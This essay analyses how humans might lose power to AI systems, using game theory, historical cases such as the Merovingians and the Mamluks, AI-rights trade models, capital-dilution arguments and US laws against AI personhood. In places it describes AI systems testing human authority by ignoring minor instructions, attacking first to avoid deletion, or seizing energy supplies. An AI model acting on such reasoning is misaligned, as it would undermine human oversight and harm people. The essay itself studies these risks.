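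Hume also thought that a government could last "for several ages" while wealth and power were in different hands. A rich class with no share in the constitution has no pretext for claiming authority, and the public dislikes usurpers. But a class with even a small share can gradually expand it, as he thought the House of Commons had done in England. By this reasoning, AI systems could produce most of a country's wealth for a long time without gaining any formal authority. The first minor grants of authority, such as a right to sign contracts or vote a client's shares, might then matter more than another jump in ability.

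### Legal power and the power to get around it

In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (2008), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson studied what happens when the law gives power to one group but another group is better placed to use money or force. Effective control depends on both *de jure* and *de facto* power. *De jure* power is formal political authority, which comes from institutions, as a vote does. *De facto* power is what a group can get by other means, including bribery, lobbying, organisation and violence.

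Their main result is that a reform can transfer de jure power without changing much else. Losing that power gives the old elite more reason to invest in de facto power, which may offset the reform partly or completely. A country can then become what they call a captured democracy, which keeps its elections but chooses economic institutions that favour the elite.

A stripped-down version shows how the offset can be complete. Suppose an elite spends *s* on getting its way, the law imposes a handicap *h*, and its chance of success *F*(*s* − *h*) rises with *s* − *h*, though by less and less. If success is worth *R*, the elite chooses *s* to maximise

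*F*(*s* − *h*)*R* − *s*.

The elite keeps spending until one more unit would add less than a unit of expected gain, which happens where *F*′(*s* − *h*) = 1/*R*. The difference between its spending *s* and the handicap *h* is therefore the same for every *h*. If a reform raises the handicap by 5, the elite spends 5 more and succeeds exactly as often as before. The reform works only if it makes the handicap so large that the elite would rather give up than spend that much.

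The American South after the Civil War followed this pattern. Slavery ended in 1865, and in 1870 the Fifteenth Amendment forbade states to deny men the vote because of race. But the planters kept much of their land. White elites regained control of state governments, partly through violence, and by the early twentieth century poll taxes and literacy tests kept most Black Southerners from voting.

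This kind of persistence is almost the opposite of inertia, because the elite keeps its power after the law changes by using strength it still has. After parity, people in general could be in the position of the new voters, with legal rights that a stronger party works around. That party might be AI systems or the people who own them. Legal rights would still force it to spend resources to take what it wanted, and it would spend less if it had less to gain. If people's claims came to only a tiny share of a vast economy, the stronger party might therefore leave them alone.

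### How a weaker owner can keep the prize

Game theory can show when a convention holds without superior strength behind it. In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (1976), the biologists John Maynard Smith and Geoffrey Parker tried to explain why animals settle so many disputes without a serious fight. They looked for *evolutionarily stable strategies*, strategies that, once a whole population follows them, leave a rare animal that behaves differently no better off. They found that almost any visible difference between two animals can settle a contest, including which arrived first. "Fight if you are the owner, retreat if you are the newcomer" is stable when the harm from injury outweighs the value of the prize. The reverse rule can also be stable.

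The following numbers illustrate their reasoning and do not measure anything about AI. An owner and a challenger contest a prize worth *V* = 10. Each can fight or give way. If only one of them is willing to fight, that one takes the prize at no cost. If both fight, the winner takes the prize and the loser pays *C* = 30. The challenger wins a fight with probability *p*, so against an owner who is determined to fight it can expect

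*pV* − (1 − *p*)*C* = 40*p* − 30.

This is positive only if *p* exceeds 0.75. At even odds, the challenger would lose 10 on average. By the same reasoning, the owner gains on average from fighting a determined challenger only if *p* is below 0.25.

If the challenger's chance of winning a fight is below 0.25, strength alone protects the owner. Above 0.75, the challenger gains by fighting no matter what the owner does, so the owner's best reply is to give way. Between 0.25 and 0.75, each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. The challenger stays away if both expect the owner to fight, and the owner hands over the prize if both expect the challenger to fight. Which of these happens depends on convention, so an owner who would lose seven fights out of ten can still keep the prize.

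Maynard Smith and Parker called it "paradoxical" when the weaker side holds the prize, and doubted that this happens often in nature. It requires that losing is very harmful, that both animals know for certain which of them is stronger, and that the stronger one still sometimes loses. Real animals misjudge size, so two of them may both believe they are the larger and fight. Such mistakes are less likely with human property, because an ownership convention only requires people to know who the owner is, and land registries and share certificates make that clear.

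If *C* falls to 5, as it might if the challenger no longer needed the owner's cooperation and had less to lose by falling out with her, the challenger gains by fighting whenever *p* is above one third. The owner gains by resisting whenever *p* is below two thirds. Between those values both sides fight, although they would do better on average by following a convention. Above two thirds the owner gives way. Convention therefore no longer decides the outcome at any value of *p*. If only the challenger's cost fell to 5 and the owner still stood to lose 30, then at even odds she would give up the prize without a fight.

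Inertia can therefore preserve existing control when the two sides are equally strong, provided that a failed challenge costs more than the prize is worth, but not when the challenger is much stronger and depends little on the holder. The ownership convention holds only while *p*, the challenger's chance of winning, is below *C*/(*V* + *C*), where *V* is the value of the prize and *C* is the cost of defeat. If the challenger would win nine times out of ten, defeat has to cost it more than nine times the value of the prize. If it would win 99 times out of 100, defeat has to cost it more than 99 times that value.

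The example understates how well dependence can protect an owner, because it assumes that only the loser is harmed. A challenger that needs the owner's cooperation may lose that cooperation even if it wins. Suppose the prize is worth 10 to the challenger and the lost cooperation is worth 12. The challenger would then end up worse off by 2 even if it were certain to win, so becoming stronger would not make a challenge worthwhile.

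### When respect for owners defeats itself

In *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests* (1987), Alan Grafen pointed out that the cost of a fight, *C*, depends partly on the convention of respecting ownership. Suppose animals need a territory to breed, territories last a long time and hardly any are vacant. An animal that has no territory and respects ownership will probably never breed. It loses almost nothing by fighting, even if it dies, so *C* is close to zero and the convention breaks down. Grafen calls this the desperado effect.

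The effect appears whenever a rule puts some individuals on the losing side for life. A rule that the young give way to the old does not do this, because the young can expect to grow old. Many human institutions prevent conflict in the same way. For example, a deputy who might become director has a reason to respect the director's office.

AI systems that wanted to own things or make decisions would have no such reason under a law that permanently barred them from both. A system that expects its developer to replace it next month is in much the same position. The effect disappears if the rule doesn't block any of the system's aims. Grafen's animals are a poor guide to whether an AI system will have such aims, because natural selection has shaped them to compete for territory.

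A conflict between people and AI also need not be a single fight at known odds, as it is in the worked example. Maynard Smith and Parker considered a contest with several rounds, in which each loss did more damage than the last. When the stronger animal always won, the loser retreated after its first defeat. When the stronger animal won only 70 or 80 percent of rounds, it was worth continuing until the third. An AI system, or a company using one, could likewise ignore a minor instruction to learn how firmly people would defend their authority. If such tests had few consequences for the tester, formal authority could lose its protection long before anyone seriously challenged it.

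The example also assumes that the challenger is united and that the owner has no allies. AI systems from rival companies might work against one another, which would lower the chance that any of them could displace the people in charge. Most real owners also rely on outsiders to enforce their rights.

### Kings who reigned without ruling

Outsiders protected the Merovingian kings of the Franks, whose realm covered much of what is now France and western Germany. The kings lost effective control to their chief officials, the mayors of the palace. Historians often date the change to 687, when the mayor Pippin of Herstal defeated his rivals at the battle of Tertry, but the dynasty kept the throne for most of the next 64 years. Einhard's *The Life of Charlemagne* describes a king with flowing hair and a long beard who gave ambassadors answers that his mayor had suggested or even dictated. This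 king owned one country estate, otherwise lived on what the mayor allowed him, and travelled in an ox-cart.

A mayor could have beaten such a king in any fight, but he also had to consider how the other Franks would react. In 656 the mayor Grimoald sent a child king to Ireland and put his own son on the throne, but loyalty to the old dynasty was too strong, and the attempt ended badly for both father and son. When a later king died in 737, the mayor Charles Martel ruled without replacing him but did not take the title himself. His sons put another Merovingian, Childeric III, on the throne in 743. Elfinspell's *Pippin King of the Franks* suggests that they may have wanted a king to strengthen their claim to the obedience of Aquitaine and Bavaria.

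The arrangement ended when the mayors found another source of legitimacy. According to the *Annals of Lorsch*, in the Internet Medieval Sourcebook (1996), Charles's son Pippin asked Pope Zacharias about kings who had the title but no real authority. The pope replied that it would be better to give the title to the man who had the power. Pippin became king in 751, and Childeric had his hair cut off and went to a monastery.

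The winning side wrote this history. Einhard, who served Pippin's son Charlemagne, credits the deposition to Pope Stephen, who took office in 752, after it had happened. *The Illusion of Royal Power in the Carolingian Annals* questions whether any pope took part in the events of 751. If the new dynasty invented the papal reply, it must have thought that power alone did not justify taking the throne.

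An AI-run company might keep a human owner for the same reason the mayors kept Childeric, since banks and courts still respond to the owner's signature. The comparison fails if the banks and courts are AI systems too, because the mayors needed other Franks to fight for them and pay them taxes, and so had to care what those people thought was right.

Japan's emperors kept their throne for centuries after losing most of their power. In 1192 the imperial court gave the warlord Minamoto no Yoritomo the title of shogun, and military governments held most of the real power, with interruptions, until 1867. The retired emperor Go-Toba raised an army against the shogunate in 1221, lost and went into exile. In 1333 discontented warriors helped the emperor Go-Daigo overthrow the shogunate, but one of their leaders turned on him and he lost power within about three years. The shoguns had good reason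 to keep the throne, since their own title came from the emperor.

The shoguns' rule finally ended when others became stronger. Western warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, which discredited the shogunate. The domains of Satsuma and Chōshū built modern armies and turned them against it in the emperor's name. The last shogun gave up his powers in 1867. Emperor Meiji was fifteen when his supporters proclaimed the restoration of imperial rule the following January, and men from the victorious domains did most of the governing.

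Of all these cases, Japan's gives people the most reason for hope. The emperors kept their formal authority for 675 years with little strength behind it, and that authority then helped bring down the government that had displaced them. But the emperor needed allies with armies, and those allies largely decided what his restoration meant. People who had kept only their formal authority would need allies among AI systems, or among whoever controlled them, and would have little say over the terms. Writers on AI seem to have said little about the Merovingians or the shoguns.

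### Nobles who stopped governing

The French nobility lost its position even though no one else claimed its titles. In *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856), Alexis de Tocqueville described how French lords had once governed their districts and dispensed justice. During the seventeenth century, and especially after Louis XIV began to rule in person in 1661, royal officials took over most of this work. The nobles kept their tax exemptions and went on collecting dues from peasants. Tocqueville argued that peasants had tolerated the dues while the lords governed them, but came to hate the dues once the lords did nothing in return.

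In Hume's terms, the French nobility lost the opinion of benefit first and the opinion of right later. On the night of 4 August 1789, the National Assembly voted to abolish feudal privileges, and some nobles themselves proposed giving up their own. The Assembly abolished hereditary nobility the next year.

People who lived on the output of an AI economy would resemble these nobles, because they would receive an income they no longer did anything to earn. French peasants, though, paid the dues out of harvests that barely fed them. AI systems might not resent supporting people, and doing so could take a tiny part of what they produced. Resentment would more likely come from people who owned no AI and saw others living on its profits.

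Writers on AI more often cite the British aristocracy. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, observes that landowners entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of politics, but within one or two centuries were at best minor players. New wealth came from factories and railways, which other people understood better. The essay warns that an old system can keep its outward form after the real decisions have moved elsewhere. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, made the same comparison in an interview with Rob Wiblin, and added kings who began with absolute power and became figureheads. He fears that people could become the "useless head of state" of a machine economy they do not understand.

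One commenter on the essay objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that this counts the families that survived, mostly in Britain, and leaves out those ruined by revolutions and land reforms. Both sides have a point. Even the British lords who kept their wealth lost power, and the House of Lords lost its veto over most legislation in 1911. The essay suggests that it is probably better to be a minor rich person today than a powerful lord several centuries ago. The British case is therefore evidence of relative disempowerment, in which a group loses its share of influence but stays well off, and only weak evidence that the group would go on to lose its livelihood.

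Industrialisation also took place within one species. Some aristocrats became industrialists or married into industrial families. To make a similar move towards AI, people would have to change themselves far more radically.

### Soldiers who took the state

The Mamluks are the closest of these cases to an AI takeover. They were slave soldiers, and the Ayyubid sultans of Egypt relied on them because they seemed more loyal than free men with families and tribes. Their masters bought them as boys, mostly from Turkic peoples, converted them to Islam, trained them for years and then freed them. Some writing on AI treats this training as a medieval attempt at alignment, or getting an agent to want what its makers want.

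The sultan al-Salih Ayyub died in 1249, during a war with Louis IX of France. His Mamluks won the war and captured Louis. The new sultan, Turanshah, then threatened to remove his father's senior Mamluks from their positions, and they killed him on 2 May 1250. They had been strong enough to do this for some time, but now they would lose their place in the state if they obeyed, which made them desperados in Grafen's sense. Hume remarked that a sultan must lead such soldiers by opinion, and Turanshah failed to do so.

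The Mamluks gave up the old forms of rule gradually. They made al-Salih's widow ruler and later installed a child of the Ayyubid family as nominal sultan. *Today in Middle Eastern History* (2017) describes a messy changeover that took about ten years. The sultanate they founded lasted until the Ottomans conquered Egypt in 1517. The Mamluk elite survived the conquest and, as in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, kept much of its power while a new ruler took over the formal authority.

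The Mamluks needed Egypt's farmers for food and money, and slave traders for new recruits, so they had good reasons to keep the country running. Self-sufficient AI would not have those reasons. The Mamluks also had human ambitions, and growing up together in barracks had made them loyal to one another. Nobody yet knows whether many copies of one AI system would want to act together, or would do so more readily than these soldiers did.

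In all these cases, the stronger party had grown up with the convention that protected the weaker one. The British settlers who colonised Australia had not grown up with Aboriginal conventions. They seized land and treated Aboriginal institutions as negligible, and long-established Aboriginal authority gave its holders little protection. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* uses this example to show how a far more capable AI might treat people. Today's AI systems differ from the settlers because they learn from human writing and work inside human companies, where property and office are treated as settled facts. They may know these conventions better than any Frankish noble did, but the conventions protect people only if the systems also act on them.

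## Whether law and property would go on protecting humans

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the economics of AI, argues that people don't always lose their authority when they are the weaker party. If they did, no individual would be safe today, because each person is far weaker than everyone else combined. Everyone else could easily kill that person and take what they own, yet few people live in fear of this, because other people enforce laws that protect them. Barnett made this argument in a comment on Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a post on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement.

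Barnett argues that law could protect people from AI systems in the same way, even if the systems together were far stronger. People would live as retirees do, on investments, savings and government welfare, and could trade their land or shares with AI for what they wanted. He thinks people could stay safe and comfortable, but does not expect them to stay in charge. He compares them to aristocrats, many of whom did well in the Industrial Revolution although their class lost influence. He also thinks a peaceful loss of relative power could even be good if AI systems have interests that matter morally.

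Hanson had made a similar case in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He argues that someone who has to retire abroad looks for a country with people she likes, low prices and little crime, rather than studying surveys of its citizens' values. Once robots are vastly more capable than people, living among them would be like retiring abroad. People would have few skills to offer, so they would mostly need the robots to respect their property. He thinks that in such a rich world, their income would buy a "comfortable if not central place". He adds in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that people have long used trade, contracts, law and treaties to keep the peace with strangers, who only need to be similar enough to use the same methods.

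Hanson's case depends on robots settling disputes among themselves under the same law that protects people. If they do, a robot that saw other robots rob a human would have reason to worry about its own property, so it would want the law to protect people even if it neither needed nor liked them.

That worry disappears if the AI system can be sure it would never be the next victim. Before the Civil War, courts in the American South enforced contracts between white citizens while treating enslaved people as property. The law excluded people by race and ancestry, so white merchants knew it would not exclude them and could trust the courts. The distinction between humans and AI systems would be just as clear.

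Barnett's comparison has a related weakness, because "everyone else combined" never acts as a single group. Each of the other 8 billion people is as weak alone as the person they might rob, so each wants a rule against robbery. Organising the crime and sharing the proceeds would also be very hard. Many of them need the potential victim as a worker or customer, and most can imagine being in the same position. Workers who pay for other people's pensions expect to grow old themselves, but no AI system expects to become human. The need for people as workers could also disappear, and according to *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, AI that replaces human labour would reduce society's incentives to care about humans.

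Ian Turner, replying to Barnett, asked whether chimpanzees could have set up a legal mechanism to keep humans out of their forests. People are in a better position, since they write the first laws and AI systems learn to work under them. But humans write and enforce whatever laws protect chimpanzees today, and could repeal them. For people to be safer than chimpanzees are, AI systems would need their own reasons to leave the law in place.

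### Paying for peace with trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, look for such a reason in trade. They consider AI systems that plan strategically, have goals somewhat different from people's, and are roughly as capable as humans, though possibly well above or below that level. The law now treats such a system as property. Its owner may delete or retrain it, and the state would back the owner if the system resisted, so the system has a reason to attack first.

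The model has two players, humans and AI. Each can attack, meaning try to disempower the other permanently, or leave the other alone. If AI systems had the right to make contracts, the two could also trade, and each side would gain 3 from every exchange. The payoffs are illustrative, and only their order matters.

| | Under today's law | With contract rights, after 2,000 trades |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
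| Only one attacks | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other |
| Neither attacks | 3,000 each | 6,000 each |

Under today's law, humans and the AI each do better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side holds back, attacking raises the attacker's payoff from 3,000 to 5,000, and if the other side attacks, it raises the payoff from nothing to 1,000. So both attack, although both would prefer peace. Threatening the AI with punishment changes little, because it already expects its owner to shut it down.

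Giving AI systems a right not to be deleted might help, but Salib and Goldstein think it would be fragile. People could still make the AI work for them, but they would have to leave it more than 1,000, or it would do better to fight. They would also have to keep more than 3,000 for themselves, or they would do better to leave the AI alone. Both conditions can be met if the two sides have 5,000 to divide, but not if they have only 3,999, as when a lone attack yields a little less.

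Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue those who harm them, as companies can. An AI might then trade with humans, for example by inventing a vaccine in return for computing time. One such trade is worth far less than a successful attack, but an attack ends all future trade. In their model, each side gains 3 units per trade, so after 1,667 trades each has gained 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking.

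This makes peace possible but does not guarantee it, because each side should still attack if it expects the other to. Let *T* be the total gain from trade and *q* the probability that the other side will keep the peace. Trading is better than attacking if

*qT* > 5,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*), or *q* > 1,000/(*T* − 4,000).

Each side must be 99.9 percent sure of the other when *T* is 5,001, but only 50 percent sure when *T* is 6,000 and about 17 percent sure when it is 10,000. Law can provide some of this confidence. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting AI these rights would signal that people intended to trade, and that judges and police would by default enforce the law as written.

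The model also leaves out discounting, which counts later gains for less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean that peace required more trades, but this is true only if both sides are patient enough. If each trade is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before, an endless series of trades is worth only 3/*d*, which exceeds 5,000 only when *d* is below 0.0006. The exact threshold means little, because the payoffs are invented. But *d* also includes the chance that trade will end, so an AI that expected to replace its human suppliers within a few years would have much less to lose by attacking them.

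### What people would have to sell

For trade to last, people must continue to have something that AI would buy. They could sell land and other resources until AI had bought them all, and after that they would have to sell their work. Salib and Goldstein think this might remain possible even if AI were better than people at every job, because of comparative advantage. In their example, a tax lawyer named Alice earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still comes out ahead by hiring Betty, who takes an hour and charges $300, because half an hour of Alice's time is worth $500.

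An AI can copy itself, so it would not run short of time as Alice does, but it might run short of chips. In the second example, an AI wants to find as many prime numbers as possible and would rather not use computing power to steer repair robots. It hires people to look after its servers and pays them in vaccine formulas. People don't need AI chips to live, so employing them doesn't use any up.

The result is different if the AI is short of energy, because people need energy too and, by assumption, the AI would do the same work with less of it. The AI would then do better to take over the world's power supply and, in Salib and Goldstein's words, "let humans starve in the dark." Comparative advantage therefore ensures that people can do useful work, but not that the work will pay enough to live on. They can survive by working only if an AI gains more from their work than it would from the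 land and energy that keep them alive.

Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade discourages violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. But everyone in these cases was human, and neither side could do without human labour. Salib and Goldstein accept that giving AIs rights would not save humanity from an AI that could reliably overpower it and needed nothing from it.

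They expect incentives for peace to survive even well short of that point, partly because war is wasteful. Suppose a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each could expect 40 percent from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful division that gave them more. If the AI instead had a 95 percent chance of winning, it could expect 76 percent from a war and people could expect 4 percent. Peace would still be better for both, but it might leave people with as little as 4 percent and no more than 24. So peace between unequal parties can last even as the weaker party's share shrinks.

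### How owners could lose their share

Christiano has remarked that if property were truly secure, people could opt out of the race to build AI, keep their land and resources, and take their time. He thinks they can't, partly because someone might attack them and partly because most resources, above all those in space, don't belong to anyone yet. Whoever has the best technology will claim more of these unowned resources, and even perfect protection of what people own today would not give them a share.

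The AI researcher Beren Millidge raises a similar worry in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*. Even if people own all the capital when AI begins to transform the economy, and nobody uses force, he expects them to lose their economic dominance in five steps.

He first argues that today's owners of capital, like the landowners of the Industrial Revolution, could hold the wrong assets if future wealth comes from computing power, AI systems or things nobody has thought of yet.

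Millidge then argues that investors can't remedy this by owning a little of everything, because index funds buy established companies, whereas much of the growth comes from new firms that may need little outside money. *Capital in the 22nd Century* similarly notes that the sultan of Oman could invest directly in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, but an American with an ordinary retirement account could not.

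Owners of capital also don't capture everything that others produce with it. Suppose people own all the computing power and rent it out at $60 an hour. If one AI-run business makes $60 from an hour of it and another makes $100, the second keeps $40, which it can invest. To prevent this, the owners would have to act together as a monopoly and know what every customer could afford. Millidge thinks this is impossible in a fast-changing economy, where even the customers can't predict what they will earn.

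Next, these losses compound. If newcomers take 1 percent of the value in each round of growth, Millidge argues, the original owners' share shrinks geometrically towards zero. This is right, but the decline can be much slower than it sounds. Let *g* be the economy's annual growth rate and *L* the fraction of new wealth that goes to newcomers, with the rest going to existing owners in proportion to what they have. Each year the original owners' share falls by a fraction

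*Lg*/(1 + *g*).

If the economy grows by 20 percent a year and *L* is 1 percent, the share takes more than 400 years to halve. If *L* is 50 percent, it halves in about eight. Millidge thinks existing owners today probably capture less than half of new value, so he would expect a halving time closer to eight years.

Finally, he argues that owning shares mostly lets people prevent the worst abuses. Shareholders know much less than managers about what goes on inside a company, and those who own a little of everything have little reason to look closely at any one firm. AI managers would be faster and better informed than human ones, so people could lose effective control long before they lost their shares.

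This argument is weakest where it compares AI to the industrialists who displaced the aristocrats. Those industrialists were human, so the human share of wealth stayed at 100 percent. That share would fall only if AI systems accumulated wealth for themselves, or if companies did so without any person really benefiting. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* argued that people would keep most of the capital if they could build competitive AI that was fully loyal to them. The commenter likened this to aristocrats with a given share of the capital having the same share of industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them.

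*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a case in which shares of wealth would not change, because everyone has an equally good AI adviser and so earns the same return. But people also have to live on their wealth. If they spent 2 percent of it each year and AI-run firms reinvested everything, human wealth would fall behind the firms' wealth by 2 percent a year even with equal returns.

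### A shrinking share of a growing economy

Suppose, for whatever reason, that the human share of wealth falls by 2 percent a year while the economy grows by 20 percent. (In the formula above, this happens when newcomers take 12 percent of new wealth.) The share halves in about 34 years. By then the economy is about 490 times larger, so human wealth has grown by a factor of

(1.20 × 0.98)³⁴ ≈ 250.

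People would fall further behind AI while becoming far richer than anyone is now. Millidge expects roughly this, over a transition of decades or centuries in which most people may live much better than today. The dilution argument therefore gives little reason to fear poverty, as long as people spend their money on things AI can make in ever larger amounts.

Because the supply of land is almost fixed, its price would rise about 490-fold if all owners, human or not, spent the same fraction of their wealth on it. Human wealth would rise only 250-fold, so people could afford about half as much land as before. After about 340 years at these rates, they could afford a thousandth as much. They might then be able to buy almost any manufactured good but not a farm.

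Political influence also depends partly on share of wealth, because a lobbyist has to outspend opponents. Suppose people start with 90 percent of all wealth, AI-run interests hold the rest, and both spend the same fraction of theirs on lobbying. At first, people outspend AI-run interests nine to one. Once the human share has halved to 45 percent, AI-run interests spend more, even though people are spending 250 times as much as they used to. People's votes don't shrink as their share of wealth falls. Millidge expects human political power to last longer than economic power. Because welfare states and state power have been growing, he also thinks people who no longer take part in the economy would probably receive a significant surplus from it.

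Many people would need such help, because the 250-fold gain is only an average. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that humans will by default still earn significant income from capital after wages disappear, but that only a small fraction of them will own that capital. Everyone else would depend on governments to tax the owners. Laws that made property harder to take could protect the owners and leave most people worse off.

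People might keep their property even if they lost their political influence. Salib and Goldstein point out that American courts enforce the contracts of foreign companies and immigrants, who cannot vote in federal elections. Governments rarely tax such groups so heavily that their rights become worthless, because governments benefit from doing business with them. Governments would not have this incentive to protect people who had nothing left to sell.

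### Laws against AI ownership

Several US states have passed or are considering laws that would stop AI systems from owning anything in their own name. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), Idaho enacted a law against AI personhood in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, has challenged Utah's law, and the case was still pending in June 2026. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill in March by 94 votes to 2. According to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood*, the bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, said AI should have no more rights than a hammer.

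Other bills had not become law when these sources appeared. *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (AI Law Wiki, 2026) reported that a Tennessee bill to exclude AI from the definition of "natural person" was awaiting the governor's signature in late April. The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending in June, along with bills in Missouri, Ohio, South Carolina and Washington. In September, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reported that Kentucky representative Adrielle Camuel was introducing a bill to confirm that AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability.

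The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood. It would also deny them legal rights as spouses, managers or property owners, according to *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition to State-Level Laws*. FastDemocracy's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* shows that the bill went to a House committee in October 2025 and had hearings that autumn.

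Few of the bills' sponsors seem to have had human control of the economy in mind. The Regulatory Review reports that many legislators mainly wanted to stop companies from blaming their software for accidents. Washington's bill, which followed a local vote to give a river legal rights, would deny such rights to AI, the weather and astronomical objects.

Such laws could still slow the loss that Millidge describes, because an AI system that cannot own anything cannot accumulate wealth in its own name. They also fit his advice to prevent AI populations that can copy themselves, do business and support themselves financially. But they would rule out the contracts that Salib and Goldstein hope would keep the peace. If those contracts did keep the peace, they would also make AI systems rich, and the human share of wealth would probably fall.

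Which policy is better depends on the AI systems' goals. Giving property to systems that are loyal to their owners creates rivals for no reason. But if the systems have aims of their own and people can't reliably control them, denying them property gives them less to lose by fighting. The laws don't distinguish between these cases. None has an expiry date, according to The Regulatory Review, so a legislature that wanted to offer AI systems a bargain would first have to repeal its ban.

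A ban on AI ownership also does little to give human owners effective control. The AI systems that run the shipping company can act through it without owning it, since the company is already a legal person and its human directors approve whatever the systems recommend. An AI with its own money to hide could find someone willing to lend a name and a bank account. The ban would still have some value, because a court could always find a human or a company to hold responsible. Ohio's rule against AI managers goes further, but a company could comply by appointing a human manager who signs everything.

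Rules about how companies are run might do more. Millidge suggests requiring a human in the loop, or at least systems that people can audit and control. For the shipping owner, this could mean auditors who don't rely on the same AI as her managers, and a right to replace the software without stopping the fleet. Both would cost money, and a state that required them would put its own companies at a disadvantage. Many shipowners already avoid stricter rules at home by registering their vessels in Panama or Liberia.

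## Gradual disempowerment and the need for human participation

A shipowner who registers her vessels in Liberia may have nothing against the stricter rules at home. Her rivals have lower costs, and she has to keep up with them. *Gradual disempowerment* is the loss of human influence through many choices of this kind, as institutions come to need people less, without any coordinated seizure of power by AI. Jan Kulveit and five co-authors circulated the main account of it in January 2025, and a version appeared that July at ICML, one of the largest conferences on machine learning. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make six claims:

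1. People take part in large systems such as economies, governments and cultures, and these systems broadly give people what they want. Nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep the systems serving people. People act on them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems need human work and thought.
3. If the systems need less human work and thought, people will have less influence by either route.
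4. Some systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make another worse. Wealth can buy influence over the law, for example, and the law can then create more wealth.
6. If enough systems drift away from what people want, especially at the same time, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes. In the worst case they could not keep themselves alive.

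*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the EA Forum, disputes the first claim, citing a study of 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. The study found that when a majority of citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally lost. This does not refute Kulveit and his colleagues, who say in a footnote that they do not regard today's institutions as just, or as satisfying every human preference. The finding may even make their later claims more worrying, because if voting already gives ordinary Americans little say, much of what they get from companies and governments probably comes from being needed, and AI would remove that need.

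### Being needed

According to Roman tradition, the plebeians walked out of the city in 494 BC, during a dispute over debt, and camped on a nearby hill. They made up much of the army, and the patricians had wars to fight. To get them back, the patricians let them elect tribunes with the power to protect plebeians. The plebeians could win this without being better generals or lawyers than the patricians, because they were hard to replace.

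Kulveit and his colleagues correct step 1 of the turning point argument by adding *dependence* as a third support for human control, besides the capability advantage and inertia. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and broadcasters need audiences.

Dependence on human work could outlast people's capability advantage over AI, since Lee thinks AI may need people's manual work for another fifty years. It could also end first, because AI that was cheap but worse than a good clerk could leave most clerks with no bargaining power while people were still the most capable agents.

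Being needed protects people only if they can withhold what others need from them. The plantations of the American South could not have run without enslaved people, yet their owners treated them with great cruelty. In Qatar today, foreigners are close to nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work, but cannot vote. The plebeians had an advantage over both groups because they could leave and take their weapons with them. A ban on strikes, or close monitoring by AI systems, could therefore weaken workers' protection long before anyone automated their work.

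Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar point about dictators in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. Dictators have often treated people badly even though they needed them to work and fight. But because they needed them, they had to keep them alive and productive, and had to worry about rebellion if they went too far.

### Wages, audiences and taxes

Most adults live mainly on what they or their families earn by working. Employers compete to hire them and companies compete to sell them things, which is why so much of the economy produces food, houses and films. If AI did the work more cheaply, wages would disappear, and so would much of people's spending. Companies could still grow by selling chips, power and robots to one another, so economic growth would no longer depend on people having enough to eat.

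*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that competition gives AI systems no reason to own anything. A person can stay competitive by telling her AI to make as much money as possible and never checking on it, and still keep the profits. The economist Tyler Cowen, in his response to the theory, also seems to assume that people will own all AI and so control it. Mowshowitz thinks this is plainly wrong, because many people will choose to make their AI systems fully autonomous. The two sides are closer than they look, because an owner who never checks on her AI may well stay rich but no longer has much part in deciding what the economy produces or where it is going.

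Cultures also need people to carry them on. The Shakers, a Protestant sect, required all their members to be celibate. They had several thousand members in the United States in the mid-nineteenth century and kept going through converts and adopted children, but only a handful are left. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is mostly critical of the theory, but accepts that limits like this have kept cultures within a range where people stay alive and productive, and that AI could remove those limits. In his interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud discusses a culture that machines increasingly shape by communicating with one another. An idea could spread widely in such a culture even if it ruined the people who believed it, because machines could pass it on without them.

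One objection is that people would still be the customers. If they own nearly all the wealth, they decide what sells, and few of them will pay for a culture hostile to their survival. People exploited by AI products would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing. This objection is reasonable for harms that show within a few years, as addiction usually does, but weaker for harms that look like success. A woman who lets AI make all her decisions might be richer and more relaxed than her neighbours, so they would copy her.

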